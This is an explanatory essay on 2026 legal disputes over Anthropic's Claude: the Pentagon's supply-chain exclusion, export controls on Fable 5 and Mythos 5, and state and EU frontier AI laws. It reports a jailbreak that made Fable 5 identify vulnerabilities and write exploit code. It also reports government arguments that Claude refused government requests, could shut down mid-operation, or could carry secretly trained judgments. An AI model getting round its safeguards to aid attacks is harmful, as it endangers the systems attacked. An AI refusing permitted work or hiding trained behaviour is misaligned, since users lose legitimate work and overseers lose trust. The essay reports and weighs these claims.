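In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic's AI model, Claude, from its supply chain because the company would not let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic then sued the Pentagon, which was its customer, whereas xAI's suits were against states. Anthropic filed in two courts, winning in California in August and losing in Washington in September.

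### From a contract to an exclusion

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic received a top secret clearance after an 18-month review and, in July 2025, won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the Pentagon's work. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

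In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" term into its AI contracts.

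Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would issue a supply chain risk designation, a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products on security grounds. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

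The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Read literally, the ban would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3. It relied on a memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also the Pentagon's negotiator and described Anthropic as a "hostile party." On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

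### Two statutes and two courts

The determination rested on two laws, and Congress gave each its own route to court, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. Anthropic could challenge the use of the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, before a trial judge, and it sued in San Francisco. Challenges to the use of the second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed in both courts on March 9.

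Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, but the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the exclusion under the second law. The appeals court weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing the military's purchases of AI "during an active military conflict," according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Contractors therefore could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and other agencies could keep buying it, MeriTalk reported.

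The final rulings came a month apart.

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Actions under review | Trump's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the formal designation | The exclusion under the second statute |
| Can openly insisting on contract limits make a supplier a risk? | No, the law concerns covert acts by an adversary | Yes, whatever the supplier's motive |
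| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Unconstitutionally late | Adequate |
| Result | Anthropic won on all but one claim | Exclusion upheld, 2 to 1 |

Lin granted summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. She rejected one claim, that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled for some agencies that had taken no final action against Anthropic.

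### Whether a military can depend on a supplier's limits

The government's case begins with the needs of soldiers in combat. Suppose a warship uses an AI system to sort radar signals, and 200 drones approach faster than the crew can judge each one. If the supplier prohibits autonomous warfare, the captain has to know whether automatic defensive fire breaks the contract. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would need to call the company in real time to get an exception. A captain under such an attack could not wait for that call. Voters can also remove a president who misuses weapons, but they cannot remove a supplier's chief executive.

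This argument does not assume that Anthropic planned sabotage. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the supplier of a critical system creates uncertainty whenever it reserves control over lawful military uses. In his view, a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but the Pentagon must be able to rely on what it buys.

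The concern extends to the model itself, because developers train models to refuse some requests. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during military operations (quoted in Reuters, *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The government also argued that Anthropic could secretly train its own moral judgments into a future version of Claude. Testing might miss this, since testers can check only the situations they think of.

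Anthropic answered that once the military has installed Claude, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or read what users type, and that the Pentagon tests every new version and decides whether to install it. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but the government later dropped that claim. According to Lin, the government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin described only one problem with Claude refusing requests. It occurred when the Centers for Disease Control was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

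Amodei had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government's argument is a strong reason to accept that offer and stop buying Claude, which Lin agreed it could do, but a weaker reason to give Anthropic a label that Congress created with saboteurs in mind. The best justification for the label is that Claude could otherwise remain in products the Pentagon buys from other companies. But Michael did not mention this problem in his memo, and Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

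### Whether "manipulate" and "deny" require bad intent

Section 3252 covers sabotage of a national security system by "an adversary" and attempts to "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that these words describe hidden attacks, and that a company does not commit one by stating its terms openly.

Section 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It refers to any person rather than an adversary, and it says "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" where the other statute says "subvert." The manipulation must be intended to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how a product works. The two courts could therefore reach different conclusions about Anthropic even if they agreed on what both statutes mean.

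In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao gave the disputed words neutral dictionary meanings. To "manipulate" is to arrange or control skillfully, and to "deny" is to decline to allow. On this reading, a developer that trains its model to refuse to select targets has manipulated the model's design and denied the buyer a function, even if it announced the limit in advance. The statute's text partly supports this reading, since Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs.

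In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the disputed words in light of the surrounding text and the law's history, and concluded that the law covers "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that, under the majority's definition, manipulation is a certainty and not just a risk whenever a contractor is willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. At the May hearing she had called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about.

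Henderson has the better argument, because the majority's definition covers many ordinary business practices. A program that stops working when its license expires also denies its user a function. The Pentagon would still have to find that the limit endangered national security, but courts rarely question such findings.

### Punishment for speech or for refusing a term

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech. For example, the claim would fail if Hegseth would have excluded Anthropic even if it had refused the Pentagon's terms privately and never spoken to a reporter.

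Lin found that the government had not proved this. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." In his announcement, Hegseth accused the company of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling." Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, and the Pentagon had no record of a security concern about them. The penalties came one day after Amodei's public statement.

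The D.C. Circuit's majority concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI (Reason, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

The timing fits both explanations, because February 27 was also the deadline for accepting the term. The ultimatum supports the majority's account, since Amodei had already criticized the government's position in public and Hegseth was still willing to keep Anthropic as a supplier if it signed. But it also weakens the security rationale, because a company that intended to sabotage its models could accept the term and still sabotage them. Nor does the majority's account explain the memo's complaints about the press. The officials probably had both motives, so the outcome can depend on how readily a court believes the government's claim that it would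 have acted anyway.

The courts differed sharply on whether to defer to the Pentagon's assessment of the danger. Since *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what a statute means, and the D.C. Circuit's majority did that for "manipulate" and "deny," but it gave the Pentagon extra deference on the size of the danger. "In our Republic," Katsas wrote, the president and the secretary of war must balance such risks. Lin accepted that national security calls for deference but found no evidence to defer to. She quoted the Supreme Court's warning in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 terrorism case, that security concerns do not justify "abdication of the judicial role."

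Lin also found errors that a judge can identify without military expertise. Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his letters. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

### The request for a rehearing

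On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Anthropic also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

The court had not ruled on the petition by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would agree to rehear the case. He bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings for the executive. Three cases are little evidence for a forecast, and appeals courts reject most requests for rehearing.

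The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). A court victory would let Anthropic compete for that work again but would not return it.

### Refusing to buy and regulating

A customer that refuses to buy leaves the seller free to sell to everyone else, whereas a regulator can forbid the sale. The government's measures against Anthropic ranged from one kind of power toward the other:

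1. The Pentagon stopped buying Claude for itself. Lin treated its right to choose another supplier as undisputed.
2. It barred contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. The D.C. Circuit upheld this under the 2018 act, so it remains in force even though Lin struck down the parallel designation.
3. Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. This was still a decision about buying, but Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out because she found that its purpose was to punish speech.
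4. Hegseth barred military contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin treated this as an exercise of sovereign power, not buying power, and the government conceded that no statute authorized it.

A very large buyer can still do some of what a regulator can. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves. That ban and the "any lawful use" term bind developers that want military business. A developer can avoid both by giving up that business, but doing so would not exempt it from a statute covering every frontier model or from export controls like those the government used against Anthropic in June.

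Anthropic's power was similarly limited because its terms restrained the Pentagon only while the Pentagon wanted Claude. Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. A developer's ban on autonomous weapons cannot keep a military from building them if a rival sells a comparable model without the ban.

The California case also complicates the argument for abolishing corporations' constitutional rights, because rights that help companies resist regulation can also protect them from officials who punish criticism. Under the We the People Amendment, Anthropic would have had no First Amendment or due process claim. It could still have argued that the formal designation violated section 3252, but Lin's ruling against the government-wide ban depended on those constitutional rights. Amodei might have sued over his own speech, but he would have had more trouble challenging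 the loss of the company's contracts.

Other companies may find it hard to win a ruling like Lin's. Trump and Hegseth announced their reasons on social media, and the Pentagon prepared its justification afterward. Officials who wrote a careful security memo first, and left the press out of it, would give a judge much less evidence of retaliation.

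## Export controls and government review before release

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off every foreign national who used its two newest models. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it shut the models off for everyone. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude in March had mainly concerned what the military and its suppliers could use, while the Commerce Department's demand concerned what Anthropic could offer to anyone. The department acted without a new statute or a published rule.

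### The order, the letter and the delay

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary review of powerful models before their release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets a developer ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of hacking ability. The developer can then give the government up to 30 days of access before any outside organization gets the model, and the two together choose "trusted partners" that will receive it early. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing AI models. According to Lawfare, Trump had dropped an earlier draft partly because opponents feared that voluntary review would become a "de facto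 licensing regime."

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organizations for defense against cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government acted after learning of Amazon's report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

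The Commerce Department used an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for specified exports. The letter covered access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5 by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter that let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 but kept the controls on Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time," as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

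Meanwhile, two White House offices requested, but did not order, that OpenAI limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and on June 26 launched the model for about 20 partners whom the government had individually approved. The Commerce Department cleared a wide release in July (The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*). OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default."

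The White House finished its voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). It did not publish the result. People who attended briefings said the framework covers closed models but not open ones, whose weights anyone can download (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

### How a letter to one company works

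The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for exports of goods, software and technology. The department usually publishes a rule that applies to every exporter of an item, but it can also send an is-informed letter, which is private and takes effect at once. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and they often precede a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

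The law also covers some transfers within the United States. If a company in San Francisco gives controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in its office, the regulations treat this as an export to Canada, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply to American citizens or permanent residents, so the June letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve them. A developer that could verify its users' nationality might have kept its American business.

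Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the letter and that none had to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but they do not have to approve a letter that creates the need for a license. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing transparent rules for everyone, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

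Courts have limited power over such letters too. Because export control decisions are exempt from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, a company cannot use that law to argue that the department ignored evidence or failed to give adequate reasons. It can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority under the statute, but the second argument is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company claimed that the department had no authority to blacklist it over allegations of forced labor. The D.C. Circuit required a clear violation of the statute, found none and refused to suspend the listing.

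A judge would therefore probably not have considered whether Amazon's findings justified taking Fable 5 offline, but could have considered whether typing a question into it is an export at all.

### Whether using a model is an export

Someone in Paris who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is not a "release" of the technology. In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department explained that potential access to a technology alone does not count as a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works. In three opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, the department also told businesses that customers abroad could use cloud software without an export taking place. The opinions were still on the department's website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department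 Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control remote access to restricted technology. Critics infer that the department did not already have this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

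The department's most plausible reply is that access to a model's answers could pass on part of the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends the model enormous numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay in the Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work backward from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

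*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests another defense. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, including their answers about cooking. Rozenshtein concludes that the government could justify such a broad ban only if Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

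The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which is a strange basis for cutting off Canadians. Its other basis was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That power fits the facts better, but the department still has to identify an export.

The critics have the better reading of the regulations as applied to ordinary users. The government's position is much stronger for the weights, since a copy of them is a copy of the model, but a control on weights would have affected some Anthropic employees and no customers. The critics might still have lost in court, because they would have had to show a clear violation, and an agency can usually change its earlier interpretation if the statute allows both readings. The major questions doctrine would have given them another argument,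 but it is less reliable when the government invokes national security.

### The free speech claim

Anthropic or its users could have argued that the license requirement was a prior restraint, as Daniel Bernstein did over his encryption program. They would first have had to persuade a judge that a model's answers are speech, a question no appeals court has decided.

The government would have replied that it objected to what the model could do to computer systems, not to any idea it expressed. If a judge accepted that, the order would face intermediate scrutiny, and its breadth would be a problem because it barred even a French student in Boston from asking Fable 5 about poetry. The government could answer that only Anthropic's safeguards prevented someone with access to the model from using it for hacking, and that someone had just found a way around them.

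Legion LegalTech, which builds drafting software for lawyers, made a related argument when it sued on June 23 over the letter. Congress has barred presidents from using emergency sanctions to restrict "informational materials," and Legion argued that the models and their answers qualify. But that exemption is in the emergency powers law, and the Export Control Reform Act has no equivalent.

### The security case for the order

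David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest defense of the government. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides showed officials a jailbreak that made a cyberweapon usable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused.

Anthropic's own description of its technology supports some of this. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. An official who believed those safeguards had failed could not wait months for a public rule, because nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital or power grid.

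Several critics of the government's methods accept part of the argument. The law firm Mayer Brown calls the legal theory novel but finds a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Christakis' *The Anthropic episode* accepts that the order may reflect a real cybersecurity concern, though it may also have been disproportionate. Dario Amodei himself wrote that month that the government should be able to block a model if outside testing found unacceptable risks.

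The evidence about this particular jailbreak is much weaker. Anthropic reports that all eight other models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The letter did not restrict any of OpenAI's models. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but the government has never published evidence against it. Kessler told Congress only that the department had evaluated the risks and that the government makes its own assessments. American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, according to CEPA, a think tank.

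The order was also poorly matched to the danger. American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign ones can, so a ban on foreigners made sense mainly as a quick way to get the whole model offline. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames this mismatch on a lack of proportionate remedies. One such remedy might have been for the department to require stronger filters within a week.

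A short pause on June 12 is defensible given what officials may have believed that evening. Keeping Fable 5 offline for 18 days would need evidence that the model gave attackers something they could not get from other models.

### What Anthropic conceded

Anthropic complied within hours while disputing the government's reasons. It argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had sued the Pentagon in two courts in March, but it apparently never sued over the letter. It may have expected negotiations to work faster than litigation, and a lawsuit would have been risky under such deferential review.

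Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also refuses more harmless coding requests. The company also promised to give the government expanded access to important models and their safeguards before release, staff to work alongside official testers, computing power for research and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. Some of this continued nearly two years of work with the government. Lutnick lifted the controls on similar conditions, which required Anthropic to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

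Anthropic accepted duties that no statute imposed, although it did not agree that the letter was right. Lutnick could send another letter if the company neglected those duties.

Legion dropped its lawsuit once its access returned, so no judge ruled on whether the letter was lawful. Its chief executive later told a court under oath how the ban affected a small customer (Rothrock, 2026, *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*). He learned of the ban only when Fable 5 stopped working, with four large projects under way. He has since had to consider moving engineers from product development to building backups with other companies' models. He said he does not oppose careful government review but cannot plan for rules he is not allowed to read.

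### The lawsuit over the unpublished framework

Rothrock gave that declaration in support of Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that had requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four federal offices on September 1. The group wanted the text, the government's legal authority for it and the names of the trusted partners. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that the executive branch was deciding who may release advanced models without apparent authorization from Congress. More than two dozen organizations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

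According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government found 30 records totaling 60 pages, including a seven-page framework dated July 31. On October 30 it refused to release any of them, claiming exemptions for every page. No ruling on those claims had appeared by November 6.

One of the exemptions it claimed for the framework protects classified national security information. But The Next Web had reported in August that only the tests and thresholds were classified, not the framework itself. The government may have classified the document later, or the report may have been wrong. There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, since a foreign hacker could learn from them which abilities worry American officials. The case is much weaker for keeping the procedure secret, such as how long a review lasts or how a company can contest the result.

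### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the main case for calling the system "de facto licensing," arguing that the steps together amount to a licensing regime even though no single step created one. Protect Democracy's complaint refers to a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals "almost vibes-based," as quoted by PYMNTS. The free-market R Street Institute asked whether the government now has a kill switch for American AI labs whenever someone reports a vulnerability.

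The administration calls the framework voluntary and can point to section 3(c). That is accurate for the order itself, which contains no penalty for a developer that stays out. But section 3(c) limits only what that section of the order authorizes, and the Commerce Department's powers come from a statute. Kessler connected those powers to the order when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate. He replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's path. Lutnick also wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

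De facto licensing means that companies wait for government approval before release even though no law requires them to. GPT-5.6 fits that definition. OpenAI had planned an open launch, limited it at the government's request and waited until officials cleared the model on July 8. The company might have wanted to cooperate anyway, but it made its decision two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. Fable 5 differs because Anthropic had already released it and the letter imposed a formal license requirement.

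There is less evidence about later models. The withheld records include 28 messages, dated from June 25 to September 17, notifying AI labs which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials were therefore still choosing early recipients more than two months after OpenAI's wide release. Bot Mutiny's account of the records does not show whether the government ever refused a release or whether a developer changed a model to get approval. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know.

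The label is therefore right for GPT-5.6 but unproven for the system as a whole. A drug company needs the regulator's approval before it can lawfully sell a new drug, whereas a frontier developer can, as far as anyone outside the process knows, release a model after 30 days regardless of the government's view. Developers of open models do not have to take part, and the government's power over other developers depends on the threat of another letter.

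Just Security argued that courts would immediately stop a mandatory permit system with no basis in statute. That is probably true of a published rule that every developer could challenge before it took effect. A private request backed by the threat of a letter is harder to challenge, because a developer has no order to contest until it refuses. A developer that wanted a ruling would have to risk losing its newest model for as long as the lawsuit lasted.

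## The binding rules in force and who wrote them

Two laws with fixed penalties now apply to frontier developers, who have no published criteria for what would prompt the Commerce Department's next letter. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act since August 2. New York's RAISE Act will follow on January 1, 2027. Under all three, a developer writes at least part of the safety rules it must then follow.

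The table applies them to an invented developer with $40 billion in worldwide annual revenue. The developer released a model without running a safety test it had promised in its framework, and this counts as one violation under each law.

| Law | Who wrote the substance | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Maximum for this developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Legislators set the duties; each company writes its own framework | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
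| RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Legislators and the governor, largely following SB 53; each company writes its own framework | A new state office and New York's attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| EU AI Act | EU legislators set the duties; outside experts drafted a detailed code; each company writes a framework within it | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.2 billion |

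This developer earns $1 million in about 13 minutes and $1.2 billion in 11 days. It would have to commit 1,200 violations in California to face fines as large as the European maximum. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

### How a company's own rules become law in California

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of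 mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The law works in four steps:

1. The company writes a safety framework. It might promise to test every new model on a set of biology tasks and to hold back any model that helps novices complete more than half of them.
2. SB 53 requires the company to publish the framework on its website and comply with it.
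3. When the company releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played.
4. If the company skips the test, or releases a model that exceeded the limit, the attorney general can sue for a penalty.

The company, not California, chose the biology tasks and the limit of one half. A company that set its limit at 90 percent would also comply. The law requires a framework to address ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models, but it sets no minimum standard for any of them. The company also decides which outsiders to hire, if any. It can revise its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could apparently loosen a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change a few weeks later.

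The company must now have a framework, publish it and follow it. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not retaliate against safety staff who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger. It may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

The legislature acknowledged in the law that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice. It made the practice mandatory because not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. A year earlier, legislators had tried to go further with California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047). Before training a model, developers would have had to be able to shut it down completely. They would also have had to give the attorney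 general access to their safety protocols. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024 (Goodwin, 2025).

Letting companies write the content has two advantages. Legislators cannot predict which tests will be useful in a year, and a duty to describe one's own practices is easier to defend under the First Amendment than a duty to adopt the state's opinion. But SB 53 is good at punishing concealment and much worse at punishing low standards. A careful company takes on more legal risk than a careless one because it has made more promises that it can break.

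In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The group could not sue under SB 53 because only the attorney general can seek the penalty in court.

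SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a developer's framework forbade a use that the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term allowed, California probably could not punish the developer for honoring the contract.

### New York's copy and Europe's stricter version

The legislature's version of the RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and replaced a threshold based on computing power with California's $500 million revenue threshold (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

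Hochul's stated reason was that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A reposted news report, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, says she proposed the changes after lobbying from the tech industry. Both accounts can be true. Companies could benefit from the final text without writing it, because it matched California's law and so saved them from following two different sets of rules.

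New York's law may still turn out stricter than California's. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive developers' reports and can write regulations (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). California gave no agency a comparable general power. The New York office could, for example, specify how much detail a framework needs, although a developer might then argue that the office had exceeded its authority.

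The EU's AI Act gives companies less discretion. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it in 2025, with comments from developers, civil society groups and others. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act.

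A developer that signs writes its own framework, as in California. But the European Commission can evaluate the model itself and restrict its access to the European market, as The Next Web reported when these powers took effect. It can therefore reject a framework's safeguards as inadequate even if the company followed them fully. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can punish only broken promises, false statements and missing documents. An American company can avoid the EU rules only by keeping its models out of Europe, so European officials may have more say over its safety testing than any American legislature.

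### Rules that companies impose alone

Developers write their terms of use without a legislature's involvement. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, restrict customers from using a model's answers to build a competing model, and either company can close the account of a customer it believes has done so. Developers also decide who can use their most powerful models. When Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to selected organizations, a hospital that wanted to use the model to find security flaws in its own network had no right to access it.

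Some terms also keep disputes out of court. OpenAI's 2023 terms sent most users' claims to private arbitration, one user at a time, unless the user opted out within 30 days. The Supreme Court strengthened such clauses in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). AT&T had charged the Concepcions $30.22 in sales tax on phones it advertised as free. California's courts often refused to enforce contracts that barred customers from suing as a group over small sums, but five justices held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides that state rule. Few people will spend months pursuing $30 alone, so a clause written by a company can in practice cancel a consumer's legal right.

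Arbitration clauses do not bind the government. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Court let a federal agency sue an employer even though the injured worker had agreed to arbitrate. By the same reasoning, a state attorney general can sue a developer whose users have all given up their right to go to court.

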